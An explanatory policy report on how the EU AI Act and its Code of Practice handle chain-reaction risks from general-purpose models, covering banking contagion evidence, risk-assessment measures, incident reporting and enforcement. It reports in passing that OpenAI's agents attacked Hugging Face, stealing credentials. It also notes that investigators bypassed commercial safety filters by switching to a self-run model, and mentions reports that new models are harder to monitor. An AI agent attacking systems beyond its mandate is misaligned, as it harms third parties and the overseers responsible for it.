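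Banking offers good evidence that cascades can stop on their own. Kaufman and Scott describe a simulation by Craig Furfine of loans between American banks in early 1998. If the largest borrower had failed and its lenders had lost 5% of what they had lent it, no other bank would have failed. At a loss rate of 40%, only two to six others would have failed, together holding less than 1% of the industry's assets. In that case the first failure causes several others, so R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, starts above 1, but the cascade stops because the remaining banks have enough capital.

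The failure of Continental Illinois in 1984 supports the same conclusion. Nearly 2,300 banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The government protected all of them, but congressional staff calculated that without this protection, only 27 banks would have become insolvent even if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the estimated loss.

People and regulators can also intervene. Hugging Face shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that sudden market crashes caused by high-speed trading have so far reversed quickly. They conclude, with qualifications, that financial authorities' existing tools, such as capital requirements and trading halts, can handle the systemic risk from AI.

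Banking offers strong evidence of contagion through loans, but much weaker evidence of the mechanisms that matter most for AI. Kaufman and Scott found that trouble spread almost exclusively to banks with similar exposures. Widespread use of one model could create similar exposures among firms that have never lent each other money. Kaufman and Scott also wrote before the 2008 crisis, when the insurer AIG turned out to have large exposures that its trading partners couldn't see. When AIG ran into difficulty, those partners rushed to close their positions.

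People take time to intervene, too. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its agents' activity until 20 July. Leading commercial models' safety filters also blocked requests from Hugging Face's investigators because the requests contained real attack code, so the investigators switched to a model they could run themselves.

A backup only helps if it is independent of the system it replaces. A hospital with two scheduling systems from different suppliers has little protection if both run on the same model and the model fails. Capital and backup generators don't have this weakness, and they are the best reason to expect most cascades to stay small. But it may be hard to find out whether a backup AI system is independent. The ESRB warns that financial institutions struggle to establish where they use AI, including in products from outside suppliers.

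## What must model providers do about chain reactions?

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk has four duties:

1. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
2. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks.
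3. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, and to national authorities where appropriate.
4. It must keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

Article 55 doesn't mention chain reactions. The second duty can still cover them, because the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and the severity of a blackout depends partly on what else stops working as a result. But the article doesn't specify how to assess this or how many steps ahead a provider has to look.

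The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes into much more detail. Signing it is voluntary. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the text of its Safety and Security chapter, describes the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance with the Act, but not as conclusive evidence of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

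A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does. The Commission takes the Code into account when judging these alternative approaches, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI.

### Where the Code puts chain reactions

The Code treats a chain reaction as something that can make a risk worse, and does not include it in the list of risks that every signatory must assess. Appendix 1.2.2 of the final text, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists "compounding or cascading" as one of six contributing characteristics. A risk has this characteristic if it "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions".

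The other five are risk that grows with a model's capabilities, risk that grows with its reach, speed, difficulty of reversal, and asymmetric impact, where a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm. Asymmetric impact is close to the "particular event" in recital 110, so the two halves of the chain-reaction clause appear in separate entries.

Signatories consider the six contributing characteristics when judging whether a risk is systemic, but the Code sets no minimum number and gives them no weights. A risk could have all six and still not be systemic if it lacked any of the three essential characteristics, which come from the definition in Article 3(65).

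The Code rewords one of those essential characteristics in a way that could matter for cascades. Under its wording, the *impact* must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. A dangerous capability that reaches many customers may therefore not be enough, because the harm itself would have to spread too. If the difference became important in a dispute, the Act's definition would prevail, as the Code's glossary confirms.

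The mandatory list in Appendix 1.4 has four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The drafters compiled it "taking into account international approaches" under Article 56(1) and recital 110, which did not commit them to including everything in the recital. The table compares the list with the recital.

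| Risk in recital 110 | Where it appears in the Code | Must every signatory assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, and problems of control or alignment | Loss of control; misuse also under weapons and cyber offence | Largely |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Specified risk | Yes |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Specified risk | Yes |
| Tool use and interference with physical systems or critical infrastructure | Cyber offence, if there is an attack; otherwise an example or source of risk | In part |
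| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Loss of control | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | An example to consider, and a source of risk | No |
| Disinformation, privacy, and threats to democratic values and human rights | Harmful manipulation; otherwise examples to consider | In part |
| A chain reaction from one event | Contributing characteristic | No |

The drafters took this approach from the start, and none of the three drafts listed chain reactions as a risk. In the first, of November 2024, cascading was one possible "course of events" for signatories to consider when describing the nature of a risk. Its list of risks had six entries, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. Discrimination was still on the list in the second draft, of December 2024. The third, of March 2025, listed only the present four risks and made it optional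 to consider discrimination.

### An attack on a city's power supply

The attacker in the earlier example uses a model to black out a city and stop its water pumps, and hospitals might also start turning patients away. A signatory would have to address this danger under five of the Code's measures before putting the model on the market.

**Identifying the risk (Measure 2.1).** For most risks, signatories compile a list of candidates, analyse the characteristics of each, including whether it can cascade, and decide which are systemic. They can skip this analysis for the four specified risks and go straight to the next stage. One of the four is cyber offence, and its description explicitly includes attacks on critical infrastructure, so the provider has to assess the grid attack. Oddly, the Code refers to chain reactions only in the analysis of characteristics, which a provider can skip for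 cyber offence even though an attack could easily cause one.

**Writing scenarios (Measure 2.2).** The provider then develops "appropriate" scenarios for the risk, which the glossary defines as scenarios in which the risk might materialise. Cyber offence has arguably materialised once the attack succeeds, so a scenario that ends with a power cut would fit the definition. A careful provider would also cover the effects on pumps and hospitals, but the measure doesn't expressly require it.

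**Modelling the risk (Measure 3.3).** Risk modelling builds on those scenarios and sets out the pathways by which the risk might materialise. In this case the pathway runs from the AI model to the blackout, as the attacker finds a flaw, writes code to exploit it, gets into the network and cuts the power. The best argument for also modelling what follows the blackout is that signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, and the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Research on failures that spread between interdependent networks is more than 15 years old, so the AI Office could reasonably argue that a risk model of a grid attack is not state of the art if it leaves out everything that runs on electricity. But Measure 3.3 doesn't name any method for modelling cascades.

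Measure 3.4 of the Code requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and it is hard to do this honestly without including the cascade. If the blackout alone causes €50 million of damage, and one time in ten it spreads to water and hospitals and causes another €1 billion, the average damage is €50 million + 0.1 × €1,000 million = €150 million, three times the figure for the blackout alone. However, the Code also accepts qualitative estimates such as "critical" or "impact: high", so a provider could give both figures the same label.

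**Deciding whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1).** For the four specified risks, the provider must define tiers in terms of what the model can do, and may add risk estimates. A tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Whether a model reaches that tier doesn't depend on whether the typical victim is an isolated office or a grid that supplies a million people. The provider must also apply a safety margin for uncertainty in its assessment and judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. Both requirements give it room to take cascades into account.

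A chain reaction therefore matters mainly to the provider's estimate of severity, and no measure expressly obliges the provider to trace it beyond the first failure. This is reasonable in practice because the provider controls the model's part in the attack, and blocking that part also prevents all the later failures. The provider probably doesn't know which of a city's pumps have backup generators. Grid operators and governments are better placed to find out, and the EU's 2022 directive on critical entities already requires risk assessments that consider how sectors depend on each other.

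But this is a better argument about who should protect the pumps than about how safe the model should be. How much a provider should spend on safeguards, and whether it should release the model at all, depends on how much harm an attack would do. A rough estimate of the cascade would be enough to make those decisions, and wouldn't require a map of the city's water system.

### When nobody attacks

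Suppose that grid operators in several countries plan their supply with assistants built on the same model, and an update makes the assistants underestimate demand. Part of the grid overloads, and the failure spreads to other regions. There is no attacker, so this isn't cyber offence. In the Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is hardly that either, because the operators could switch the assistants off as soon as they noticed the error.

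The provider would therefore assess this danger only if it identified the danger as systemic under the longer route in Measure 2.1. It can't ignore the possibility, because the examples that signatories must draw on include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. Appendix 1.3 also lists relevant sources of risk, such as unreliable performance, access to physical systems and the number of business users. On this route, the provider does consider whether the risk can cascade.

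The main obstacle to treating a chain reaction as a systemic risk is again that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. If a much weaker model would make the same mistake, the provider can skip the scenarios, modelling and estimates. It must still describe how it identified risks in its model report to the AI Office, so that the Office can challenge the conclusion. If the risk does qualify, the provider has more freedom than with cyber offence, because it may use other acceptance criteria where capability tiers are unsuitable. For example, it could set a limit on how many grid operators rely on the same version of the model without a backup.

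Separate rules in the Act cover some of the remaining cases. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The duties for high-risk uses apply mainly to the company that makes the component, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. They could exclude a planning assistant that isn't a safety component.

### Company frameworks

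Each signatory to the Code must write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how it manages systemic risk. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety work matches the Code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Few blackouts would do that much harm directly, so whether an attack on a grid counts as severe could depend on knock-on failures. But a threshold for total damage doesn't commit the company to working out how the damage would spread.

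Some frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a provider might release a riskier model if its competitors have already done so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. At the same meeting, the Office said that providers can analyse how people use a model as part of monitoring it after release. Usage data could be especially helpful for cascades, because it may be the easiest way for a provider to discover that dozens of hospitals or grid operators depend on the same model.

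### Is the mandatory list too short?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, criticised the drafters for making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional. It was concerned that companies would have little reason to look for risks they could leave out. The same objection applies to chain reactions, because they are also in recital 110 but not on the mandatory list.

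The reply relies on proportionality and the Act's focus on the most advanced models. Under the Code, the depth of an assessment should be proportionate to the risk. In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs wrote that the core of the Act's definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They also urged the Commission to make clear in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Discrimination and unreliable output are common in weaker models, so a mandatory assessment of either would fit this approach badly.

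This is a good reason not to make chain reactions a fifth specified risk, but it doesn't explain why providers needn't consider them when assessing the existing four. Requiring scenarios to include foreseeable knock-on failures would have closed much of the gap without adding to the list.

Listing a risk doesn't guarantee a thorough assessment either. Biological risk is listed, yet GovAI finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document it, and that their different methods, baselines and reporting formats make the results hard to compare.

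The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, also published in July 2025, mainly explain which models and companies the rules cover and how a provider can contest a model's classification. They don't give a method for assessing chain reactions either.

### Reporting an incident

The rules on incidents deal with indirect harm more explicitly. Article 3(49) of the Act, quoted in a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

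The Code sets a deadline for a first report on each kind of harm. The deadline runs from the moment when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

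A city blackout might not trigger the two-day deadline if engineers restore the power by evening, because the disruption would be serious but perhaps not irreversible. The provider would then have five days because of the break-in, or ten if someone died but there was no serious breach. These deadlines apply even if the model's involvement was indirect, so a death in a hospital that lost power could count.

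The first report must describe the harm, the people affected and the chain of events that led to the incident. Signatories must also investigate the effects of an incident and use what they learn in their risk assessments. After a blackout, a provider would therefore have to investigate what failed next, although nothing expressly required it to consider those further failures beforehand.

The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents supports a broad view of causation. Seghir and van den Broek, consultants at RSM, explain that an indirect link is enough, for example when an AI system's output nudges a person towards a harmful decision. But the draft concerns high-risk AI systems and, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, doesn't address the separate duty of model providers under Article 55. The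 draft may still influence how the AI Office interprets that duty, because the same definition of a serious incident, which includes the word "indirectly", applies to model providers.

It is also uncertain how many incidents the duty covers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office about that attack.

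### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But just before the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit.

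On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The last channel could help detect cascades, because such companies may notice a shared fault before the provider does.

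After the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers may show how far the harm from each incident spread, though Uuk does not list that as a topic.

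The same newsletter describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other organisations urge EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers report, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations. Relying on these declarations is a particular problem for chain reactions, because a provider can decide that an accident involving its model would not be systemic, and the AI Office would need its own knowledge of power grids or hospitals to show that the provider was wrong.

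The AI Office is still developing its methods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk. The Code's chairs recommended reviewing the safety chapter regularly, for instance every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.
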